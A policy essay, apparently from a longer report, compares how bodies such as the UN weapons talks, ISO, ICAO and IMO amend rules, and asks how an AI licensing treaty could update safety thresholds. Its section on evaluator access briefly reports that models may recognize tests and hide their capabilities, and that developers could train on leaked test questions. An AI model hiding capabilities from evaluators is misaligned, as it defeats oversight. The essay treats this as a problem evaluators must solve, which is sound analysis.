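Under full consensus, a proposal passes only if no member objects. Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control, under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). Its members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a new protocol, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. This makes new rules harder to adopt than the convention's text suggests. Under the text, any member can propose a protocol on another type of weapon, and a conference must meet if a majority of members want one. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that do.

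About 100 countries went into the November 2026 conference wanting legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording changed during the week. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the draft no longer contained any of them. The members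 agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be binding.

Russia and the United States could have let other countries write a protocol and then declined to join it. They apparently thought that even a protocol they never joined would put pressure on them. The consensus rule therefore let them veto rules for other countries as well as for themselves.

The main military powers have stayed in the talks, but the talks have not yet produced a rule. Defenders of consensus usually argue that a weapons treaty achieves little without these powers, and that they would leave if others could outvote them. Governments that wanted to ban landmines gave up on the same convention in the 1990s and wrote a separate treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China.

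In the hospital case, any one of the seven opponents could block the amendment. The forty states might agree to study the threshold, which would stay at 32 steps in the meantime.

### Ballots in standards bodies

ISO, which publishes voluntary technical standards, also works by consensus but defines it more loosely, as the absence of sustained opposition by any important group on a substantial issue. Its rules explicitly do not require unanimity.

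A national standards body, such as Britain's BSI, usually proposes a new ISO standard. The relevant committee takes it on if two-thirds of the members voting agree and enough of them (four or five, depending on the committee's size) promise to supply experts. The experts write a draft, the committee revises it, and national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO doesn't count abstentions or votes against that give no technical reasons. Committees choose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months, and the whole process usually takes about three years.

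The hospital amendment would pass with 81 per cent in favour and 19 per cent against. It would still pass if the three abstainers joined the opponents, with exactly a quarter against, but it would fail if one more state also changed sides. Even on the fastest timetable, the new threshold would come about 18 months after the attack.

An ISO standard would not bind anyone by itself, because ISO members can ignore it. The licensing treaty would have to require developers to follow it. If the treaty named a particular edition, that edition's threshold would remain in force after ISO revised it, until governments updated the reference. If the treaty named "the latest edition", an ISO committee could change developers' legal duties without another vote by governments.

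In June 2026 INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an announcement from ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies, lists advanced cyber and biological threats among those risks but gives no completion date for the framework. ANSI requires drafters to consider every objection, try to resolve it and allow appeals, but it doesn't require unanimity. Companies can be voting members of INCITS, whereas in ISO they can only send experts and try to influence their national body's vote. INCITS also represents the United States in ISO's work on information technology, so its framework could become an American proposal for an international standard.

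### Aviation and the right to differ

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which collects lessons for AI from international bodies, cites the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as an example of a body that sets global standards. ICAO has 193 member states, and its technical rules are in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944.

Member states, expert panels and other international organizations can propose a change to an ICAO annex. A commission of 19 aviation experts reviews the proposal and asks all members for comments. The Council, made up of 36 states that the members elect every three years, then votes on the amendment, which needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes. It takes effect three months after ICAO sends it to the members, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all members disapprove. Airlines and national regulators then get time to prepare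 before they have to apply it. It usually takes about two years from the commission's first review to the date they have to apply the amendment.

Introducing a standard can take much longer, even after a disaster. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted a rule on tracking airliners every 15 minutes in November 2015, and the rule applied from November 2018.

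A state that will not follow an amended standard must notify ICAO within 60 days of the amendment's adoption, which is called filing a difference. The state remains a member, and every other standard still applies to it. But other countries may refuse to recognize its aircraft certificates if its rules fall below ICAO's minimum standards, so its airlines can lose access to foreign airports if the difference is serious.

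Suppose the licensing treaty has a council of twelve states that can adopt amendments with eight votes, and nine members support the hospital amendment. The new threshold could take effect three months later. The seven countries that oppose it then file differences, so the threshold is 20 steps in 33 countries and still 32 in the other seven, including the one with the leading developer. An airport can turn away an aircraft with inadequate certificates, but governments would find it harder to keep out a foreign model that their citizens use over the internet, and almost impossible if the developer had published the weights.

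### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, once struggled to amend its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they had to put the changes into a new convention.

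The new convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which a government that does nothing has agreed. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951), which reprints the current convention in a schedule, sets out the procedure for most technical rules:

1. A government sends its amendment to IMO, which circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
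2. The committee adopts the amendment if two-thirds of the governments present and voting are in favour. At least a third of all governments in the convention must be present.
3. Governments have two years to object. The committee can choose another period by a two-thirds vote, but it must be at least one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than one-third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage.
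5. Otherwise, it takes effect six months later for every government that has not objected.

The convention's articles and the first chapter of its technical rules still need express acceptance by two-thirds of governments.

A government that dislikes an amendment can object and stay outside the new rule permanently, but other countries may then refuse to recognize its ships' certificates on that subject, which puts its shipping companies at a disadvantage. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and it loses little by doing so because the others must continue to recognize its certificates.

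Under these rules, the hospital amendment could come to a vote six months after the attack and pass by 30 to 7. Stopping it during the following year would take fourteen objections, and there are only seven. The amendment would take effect two years after the attack at the earliest.

An ordinary shipping rule can take longer still. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) groups amendments so that they take effect together every four years, starting in January 2020. Any adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates must wait for the next. An ordinary amendment adopted in December 2026 would miss January 2028 and wait until January 2032. Governments can apply a rule early. IMO encouraged this in its *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025) for an amendment on how pilots board ships, which was not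 due to take effect for more than two years.

The guidance allows a faster route after a serious accident or near miss, if a similar one is likely to affect much of the world's fleet and the existing rules would not prevent it. But the convention requires 18 months between the adoption of an amendment and the date it takes effect. A shipyard may well need that much notice to change a design, but a regulator can't wait that long to deal with a dangerous AI model that is already on sale.

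### When a powerful state opposes the majority

A two-thirds rule doesn't help if the majority is unwilling to use it. IMO's convention on pollution from ships, MARPOL, also uses tacit acceptance, although as few as one-third of its members can stop an amendment by objecting. In April 2025 governments approved a Net-Zero Framework under MARPOL, combining a marine fuel standard with a price on greenhouse gas emissions. S&P Global reported a vote of 63 to 16, or 80 per cent of the votes cast, which was more than the two-thirds needed to adopt the framework formally in October.

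The Trump administration then threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported the framework, according to gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year*. The United States and Saudi Arabia also tried to require governments' explicit acceptance of the framework, a procedure that had failed with the old safety convention. They didn't need this change, because the opponents could postpone the decision by a simple majority, even though adopting the framework required two-thirds. King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping* reports that in October 57 states voted to postpone the decision for a year, 49 voted against, and 29 abstained or were absent.

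By December 2026 most members, including the EU and China, still backed the framework, but IMO did not put it to a vote. Members instead approved the outline of a weaker plan. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would make it harder to agree on the guidelines, verification and certification that had to follow (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). He has a point, because governments that lose a vote can still obstruct the technical work. But if the majority will never vote without the strongest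 opponent's consent, the two-thirds rule works much like a consensus requirement.

The tonnage rule may also have discouraged a vote. Some large flag states, the countries where shipowners register their vessels, joined the opposition, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, so they and a few others could stop an amendment even after losing the vote.

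### Comparing the four procedures

| | Consensus in the weapons talks | ISO | ICAO | IMO safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Support needed** | No member objects | Two-thirds in favour and at most a quarter against | Two-thirds of the Council | Two-thirds of governments voting |
| **Speed** | 13 years to agree to start drafting | About 3 years | About 2 years | Generally 18 to 24 months to take effect |
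| **What a dissenter can do** | Block the rule | Ignore the standard | File a difference | Object, or take up to a year's exemption |
| **Hospital amendment** | Blocked | Passes in 18 months or more, but binds nobody by itself | Could bind within months, except in the seven states | Binds after 2 years, except in the seven states |

Majority voting usually allows a stricter text than consensus, as in the earlier example of five governments. However, ICAO and IMO can adopt strict texts partly because members know they can opt out. This works tolerably well when a state's refusal mostly affects its own airlines or ships. A common AI standard would lose much of its value if the home country of one leading developer opted out, since that developer's models could still cause harm everywhere.

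Removing the right to opt out would protect the standard but increase the risk that a powerful member leaves. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would not adhere to the shipping framework "in any way, shape, or form". A government this opposed will probably ignore a binding vote or withdraw. Both the weapons convention and the Chicago Convention let members leave on a year's notice. Consensus carries the lowest risk of such an exit, because no member can be outvoted. But it may drive out the members that want action, as happened with landmines.

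IMO's approach is probably the best starting point for AI, with much shorter deadlines. A temporary exemption gives a reluctant government time to adapt. If it refuses permanently, other members could stop recognizing its licences for any model the new rule covers, so its developers would lose customers abroad. That would give the government a reason to accept the rule, but wouldn't force it to leave the treaty if it still refused. Losing foreign customers would matter less to a country with a very large home market, such as the United States or China.

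### Who should vote, and how much each vote should count

Only governments vote in ICAO and IMO, but industry groups attend the meetings, submit papers and lobby national delegations. In INCITS, a company can vote on a standard it will later have to follow.

There is a reasonable case for giving developers a vote. They know more than most governments about whether a test works and how long a safeguard takes to build, and they may comply more willingly with a rule they helped pass. Microsoft, itself a developer, wants industry standards to come first and national regulation to build on them. But each developer would also be voting on its own costs and those of its rivals. In the hospital case, the company whose model the criminals used would vote on whether it had needed more safeguards. Companies can also dominate a committee without holding a majority of its votes, as a later section explains.

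Giving developers an advisory role seems better than limiting them to public comment, because regulators need some information that companies will not publish, such as security weaknesses and unreleased test results. Developers would have to answer the drafters' technical questions, in private where necessary, and could propose changes, but only governments would vote. Regulators could also adopt ISO's rule of disregarding objections that give no technical reason. A company could still invent a reason, but other experts could then challenge it.

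Governments would also have to decide how to weight their own votes. With equal votes, countries that host no frontier developer could impose costs on the few that do. The obvious alternative is to weight votes by each country's share of the computing power used for frontier AI. Suppose one state has 60 per cent of it, another has 20 per cent, and 38 others share the rest. If objectors with 50 per cent could stop an amendment, as with shipping tonnage, only the first state would have a veto. With a 70 per cent threshold, it would need support from the second state, or from others holding half of the remaining 20 per cent.

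Weighting by tonnage can also give power to the wrong countries, because many ships under the Liberian or Panamanian flag belong to owners elsewhere. Similarly, if votes depended on the computing power inside each country's borders, a state could gain influence by attracting foreign companies' data centres.

IMO gives states equal votes at adoption but applies a weighted test to objections. Adjustments under the ozone treaty need two-thirds of the votes and separate majorities among developed and developing countries. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of those without. If only two states had frontier developers, each would have a veto, but if five did, three would be enough for a majority of that group.

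### An emergency rule with an expiry date

The normal timetables are all too slow for an attack that criminals could repeat the next day. An international body can move faster, as ICAO did in February 2016, when its Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because of the risk of fire. The ban took effect less than six weeks later. The Council called it an interim measure, pending a new packaging standard, but it was still in force years later. Governments may hesitate to approve an emergency rule if they expect it to become permanent without another vote.

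The European Union deals with this problem through an expiry date. A 2011 regulation lets the European Commission, in some urgent cases, adopt a measure that applies at once, normally for no more than six months. The Commission must submit the measure to a committee of member states within 14 days. Under the stricter of the two review procedures, it must repeal the measure if the committee votes against it.

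A licensing treaty could adapt this as follows:

1. Any five members, or the treaty's technical staff, can report a serious incident and propose a temporary rule.
2. A committee of nine governments votes within seven days. Six votes are enough, and no member has a veto.
3. The rule binds every licensee immediately, and no state can opt out. It can only tighten the standard, and only against the danger that the incident revealed.
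4. All members vote within 120 days on whether to make the rule permanent. This requires a two-thirds majority.
5. The temporary rule ends at once if the members reject it, and after 180 days if they have not voted.

After the hospital attack, the 20-step threshold could be in force within about ten days. The members would then approve it by 30 votes to 7 within four months. But under the IMO's timetable, a permanent amendment would not take effect until at least 18 months after the vote, and the temporary rule would expire long before then. The treaty should let the temporary rule continue after a successful vote until the permanent one takes effect, or until enough governments object to stop it.

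The main danger is that a government could exaggerate an incident to hold up a rival's new model, and 180 days is longer than the lead that Amodei thinks most American developers have over one another. Applying the rule to every licensee would reduce the temptation but not remove it, because a threshold can be set to cover one company's model but not another's. Governments could also require both the United States and China to approve any emergency rule. Neither could then use the procedure against the other, but either could block a rule after an incident caused by one of its own developers.

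## Leaving technical decisions to independent scientific bodies

Even under a fast voting procedure, the hospital case asks forty governments to choose between a threshold of 20 steps and one of 32. Few of them employ anyone who could say how dangerous a model is if it gets stuck at step 24. The treaty could leave some or all of the choice to experts, in one of four degrees:

1. Experts report. They describe what models can do at 20 steps and at 32, and governments choose the threshold.
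2. Experts recommend. They propose 20 steps, and governments may adopt, change or ignore the proposal.
3. The experts' proposal stands unless enough governments vote it down by a deadline.
4. Experts decide, and governments have no vote.

Suppose that any decision by the forty governments needs a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, and that only 14 governments support the 20-step threshold. If the experts can only recommend the threshold, it fails by 13 votes. If their decision stands unless 27 governments reject it, the threshold survives, because at most 26 will vote against it. WTO rulings are even harder to overturn, since every member would have to reject them.

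### Why governments delegate

Governments delegate technical decisions partly because experts know more and can act sooner. Ten testers can revise a threshold within a week of seeing a new result, while forty national delegations have to wait for instructions from their capitals.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied Europe's independent regulators, argued in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996) that elected governments struggle to make believable long-term promises. A government may sincerely promise strict rules and then relax them when an election approaches or a national company is in trouble. If it hands the decision to a body that faces no election, others have more reason to believe the promise. An American developer might accept a costly test more willingly if it knew that Beijing could not waive the same test for a Chinese rival. This requires a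 body that Beijing cannot control, which is a good reason to make it international.

Leaving technical decisions to independent bodies weakens democratic control, because voters who dislike a threshold can't remove the experts who chose it. Majone proposed giving such bodies narrow goals, making them publish their reasons and letting courts review their decisions. He also wanted elected politicians to keep any decision that mainly takes from one group to give to another. In AI, those decisions are hard to separate from technical ones. A cyber threshold, for example, may protect everybody and also destroy the business of a developer that publishes its weights.

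Governments sometimes defer to experts without any formal delegation. Peter Haas, another political scientist, described "epistemic communities" in 1992 as networks of recognized experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. These networks have the most influence when governments are unsure where their own interests lie. Haas's best-known case was the Mediterranean, where marine scientists gained posts in several governments, which then became stronger supporters of a joint plan against pollution. Downs and colleagues call this plan shallow, so the scientists may have persuaded governments to agree only to a weak rule.

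AI has many experts, but they often disagree. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted that experts disagreed even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. They also warned that AI has no scientific discipline as robust as climate science to protect an expert panel from political interests.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, only writes reports. Its authors review published research and try to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

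Governments accept the full reports as a whole, but they approve the short summaries for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the scientists in the room. Ho and colleagues explain that every amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. This should prevent governments from inserting false statements, though they can still get true ones softened or deleted. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed graphs from the summary that sorted countries' emissions by income group, which some feared would affect the coming negotiations over who should cut emissions, but the graphs stayed in the full report.

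The main argument for the procedure is that governments will find it awkward to dispute the science later if they have approved every line of the summary. The procedure is slow, though. The panel's sixth round of assessments lasted from 2015 to 2023.

Line-by-line approval by governments would probably work worse for AI, because the important findings would often concern particular companies. Suppose a summary said that two American models and one Chinese model had crossed the cyber threshold. The American or Chinese government could have the sentence removed, leaving negotiators with a statement that some models' cyber abilities are growing.

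### Ractopamine

Experts have a stronger role in food safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body in which governments set international food standards, takes advice from separate expert committees. One of these, JECFA, estimates how much residue from a farm-animal drug a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk, and recommends limits for meat. Governments then decide whether to adopt those limits. Codex standards are voluntary, but under WTO rules, a country that follows them is presumed to be acting lawfully, and one with stricter rules is expected to justify them scientifically.

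Ractopamine makes pigs and cattle produce leaner meat. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) found its residues safe within certain limits, such as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle. Governments argued about those limits for several years before adopting them in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

The United States, whose farmers used ractopamine, had wanted the limits. The European Union, China and Russia had opposed them, and all three kept their bans. Within months Russia was demanding proof that imported meat contained no ractopamine, and in early 2013 it shut out American beef and pork. Winning the vote did not open those markets, and it was mostly the exporters who gave way. By early 2020 several of the largest American pork companies had stopped accepting pigs raised on the drug, largely to sell to China.

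JECFA had worked out how much residue a person could safely eat, but better toxicology could not have resolved the objections of many opponents, who were against giving healthy animals a drug just to make their meat leaner. The EU had banned this use of such drugs in 1996, and its objections included animal welfare and the wishes of shoppers.

Some of the dispute was about facts. The European Food Safety Authority complained in 2009 that the human evidence came from a study of only six men. China was concerned about people who eat pigs' lungs and other organs, which can contain more residue. JECFA examined Chinese data on this in 2010 and kept its limits. A larger human study might have won over a few governments, which would have mattered because the margin was only two votes, but the EU would almost certainly have kept its ban.

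An AI treaty could try to split the work of setting a safety standard, with governments deciding how much risk to tolerate and experts working out which test result corresponds to that level of risk. Britain has run its monetary policy this way since 1997. The government sets the inflation target, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate.

Inflation can be measured, but nobody can yet reliably convert a cyber test score into a number of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues had to choose most of the inputs to their estimate themselves. Experts with that much freedom could settle a question of values without noticing, by choosing a cautious or bold assumption.

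### The AI bodies so far

Four international or European bodies now give governments scientific advice on advanced AI.

| | Task | Who chooses the experts | Access to models | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International AI Safety Report** | Review evidence on abilities, risks and safety | Britain commissioned the chair, and governments nominate advisers | No right of access | None |
| **UN scientific panel** | Review evidence on opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them | No right of access | None |
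| **EU scientific panel** | Advise the AI Office and warn it of dangerous models | The European Commission selects up to 60 people | Can ask the Commission to demand information | A warning can lead to an official investigation |
| **Network of institutes** | Develop shared ways to test models | Each government staffs its own institute | Depends on each institute's law and agreements | None over developers |

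The first of these grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a review of the science. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, who gave only technical feedback. Unlike with a climate summary, no government could delete a sentence. But the project depends heavily on the British government, whose AI Security Institute houses its secretariat (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*).

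The UN panel has a broader political base. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Both candidates and appointed members must disclose their conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Two Americans and two Chinese experts serve on it in a personal capacity.

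The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. It worked this quickly partly because governments do not approve its text. The panel found that AI abilities are advancing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act.

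Bengio also co-chairs this panel, and its members cite the *International AI Safety Report* for several of their points, so governments should not treat the two reports as independent opinions when they agree. Neither group can inspect a model that a developer keeps private, and both only describe the evidence. The UN panel is also not allowed to consider military AI, a subject of great interest to its most powerful readers.

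The EU's scientific panel can do more because the AI Act gives it a role in enforcement. If its experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at the European level, they can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The Commission then decides whether to act. It may demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to test it. It can ultimately restrict the model or order it off the European market.

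### The network and its joint tests

The fourth body is a network of the institutes that test models for their governments. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

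The American, British and Singaporean institutes deliberately kept the first joint test, in late 2024, modest. They ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how each team wrote down its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long those answers could be. This let the teams discuss how differences in method had affected the results. They also used two testing platforms to see how well the tools worked together. Rival licensees would need to agree on test methods in this way before they could trust each other's scores.

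A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered AI agents, with tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). Singapore, Japan and Britain led both exercises. The United States is not on the published list of participants for either, although it is a member and home to most of the leading developers.

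The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since turned its methods into guidance. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) is meant to help outside evaluators. This work should make test results more comparable, but the network sets no pass marks and can't require developers to submit models.

### Proposals for a stronger role

Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and advanced models to study.

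"International Institutions for Advanced AI" recommends a clear buffer between the Commission's experts and politicians. A panel that represents many countries may include too few frontier specialists, but a panel made up of those specialists may lack legitimacy. The paper warns that a formal commission might fail to reach consensus and suggests that smaller, less official panels might keep up better. Standard-setting would also be slow, so the Governance Organization might need to work with faster expert bodies. The UN panel now does much of what the paper proposed for the Commission, but nobody has set up the Governance Organization.

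In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) proposes that the institutes help write the standards because they combine technical skill with government backing, a combination that ordinary standards committees often lack. Fort compares three groups in which the institutes could work.

| | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
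|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all American partners or the US itself** | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| **The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories** | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| **The global standards committee on AI, with institutes as advisers** | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

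The institutes could work in all three of Fort's groups at once. But the comparison is discouraging for a common standard, because Fort assigns safety thresholds, which rival licensees most need to share, to a group without China. The United States and China could agree more easily on plans for incidents, but those plans don't limit how dangerous a model may be. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff. Governments have since moved the institutes' network towards measurement, and the American institute now concentrates on national security.

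The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, goes furthest. It would let the institutes set a limit on training computation and revise it as algorithms improve. Above that limit, institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models and would need both the United States and China to take part.

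Under this treaty, experts decide and governments carry out the decision. A state that refused to stop its own developer would openly break the treaty, whereas today it could ignore the advice. The proposal has no rule for when institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from its own country. The American and Chinese institutes might then be the main judges of their own countries' models. Both are part of their governments, so Majone's argument for credibility would barely apply.

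The institutes would have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Institutes could therefore defend blocking or approving nearly every model, depending on how strict they were. Deciding which risks are unacceptable also requires the kind of judgement that divided governments over ractopamine. The institutes would have a firmer standard to apply if governments first agreed on a limit for risk. Belfield's proposed international agency would grow more gradually out of the same network, while national regulators decided on releases.

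### Getting the evidence out of the companies

Delegating technical decisions to independent experts always assumes that they have evidence to judge. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Developers also employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. In 2025 private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

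One remedy is secondment, in which a company lends a public institute an engineer for a year or two. Some developers argue that they can get more out of their own models in tests because they know how to prompt them. A seconded engineer would bring that skill. But an engineer who expects to return to the company has a conflict of interest (discussed in a later section). An institute could let seconded staff design tests but bar them from judging their employer's models. Government evaluators could also work inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

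Access to the models is harder to arrange. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model requests and read its answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access reveals all of them. The difference matters because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Researchers are developing tools that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outside evaluators need more than black-box access to use them on a private model.

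Voluntary agreements are a weak basis for giving evaluators access to models, since a company can withdraw or withhold the most useful material, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. A licence could make access a condition of training. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation. An international team would meet more resistance, because the US government would be very unlikely to let Chinese experts examine an American model's weights. Instead, the institute in the developer's own country could run tests written by an international team, while foreign observers watched the procedure but saw only the scores. The observers would still have to trust that the model being tested was the one the company planned to use.

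Institutes also need computing power. By the calculation in an earlier section, showing that a model succeeds at the simulated cyberattack less than 5 per cent of the time would take 7.2 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is $36,000. If an international body tested four models a year from each of five licensees, and ran ten tests of this size on each model, it would spend $7.2 million a year. Using ten times as many tokens per attempt would raise that to $72 million, which governments could afford but a small institute could not.

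Public computers would also let evaluators keep their test questions secret. When evaluators send questions to a company's own machines, the company may be able to read them and train its next model to do well on the test. Evaluators could avoid this by running a copy of the model on public machines. They would then hold the model's weights, which criminals and foreign spies want to steal, so they would need at least as much security as the developer.

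Experts with good evidence will still disagree, and a body can either publish their disagreements or obscure them. The rules for the *International AI Safety Report* let its writers record dissenting views (UK Government, 2024). The UN panel's report expresses a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, so readers can't tell who doubted which finding. The Bank of England publishes each committee member's vote on interest rates.

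When experts disagree about an AI threshold, their reasons would be more useful than the number on each side. Suppose seven of ten experts want the cyber threshold set at 20 steps and three want it left at 32. If the three think the simulated network is much easier to attack than a real hospital's, governments can pay for a harder test. If they accept the danger but think open models are worth the risk, governments should decide the matter themselves.

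Publishing dissents has drawbacks. A government can quote whichever expert suits it, and it can pressure members who are its citizens. Members of the UN panel promise not to take instructions from any government, but someone who will return to a job at a state university may still hesitate to vote against a company their government backs. The body could protect its members by publishing votes and reasons without names, but outsiders could not then see whether the experts had split along national lines.

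## Tightening standards as AI capabilities grow

A threshold starts to go out of date once governments or experts have agreed on it, because developers keep releasing more capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the length would grow about tenfold in a year while a standard stayed the same. Public models can now complete tasks of up to about 27 hours on METR's newest task set.

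| Time without a revision | Growth in task length | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **12 months** | 10-fold | 270 hours, or about 7 working weeks |
| **18 months** | 32-fold | 860 hours, or about 5 working months |
| **36 months** | 1,000-fold | 27,600 hours, or about 14 working years |

The FRONTIER Act would have the regulator review its requirements at least every 12 months. ISO schedules 18 to 36 months to develop a new standard, and IMO normally needs at least 18 months between adopting a shipping rule and applying it.

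The delay in updating a standard is longer than the interval between reviews suggests, because developers also need time to comply. Suppose a regulator reviews its standard every January and gives developers six months to comply with changes. If a model were released in February, the next review would be 11 months away, and any new rule would take effect six months after that. By then, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown 26-fold.

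A government can shorten this lag by revising its rules faster or by slowing AI development. Amodei wants legislation to slow development somewhat, with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in an accelerating loop.

### What the time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed 50 per cent of the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed.

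A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone, since the model usually finishes much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the doubling time is within 10 per cent of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20 hours.

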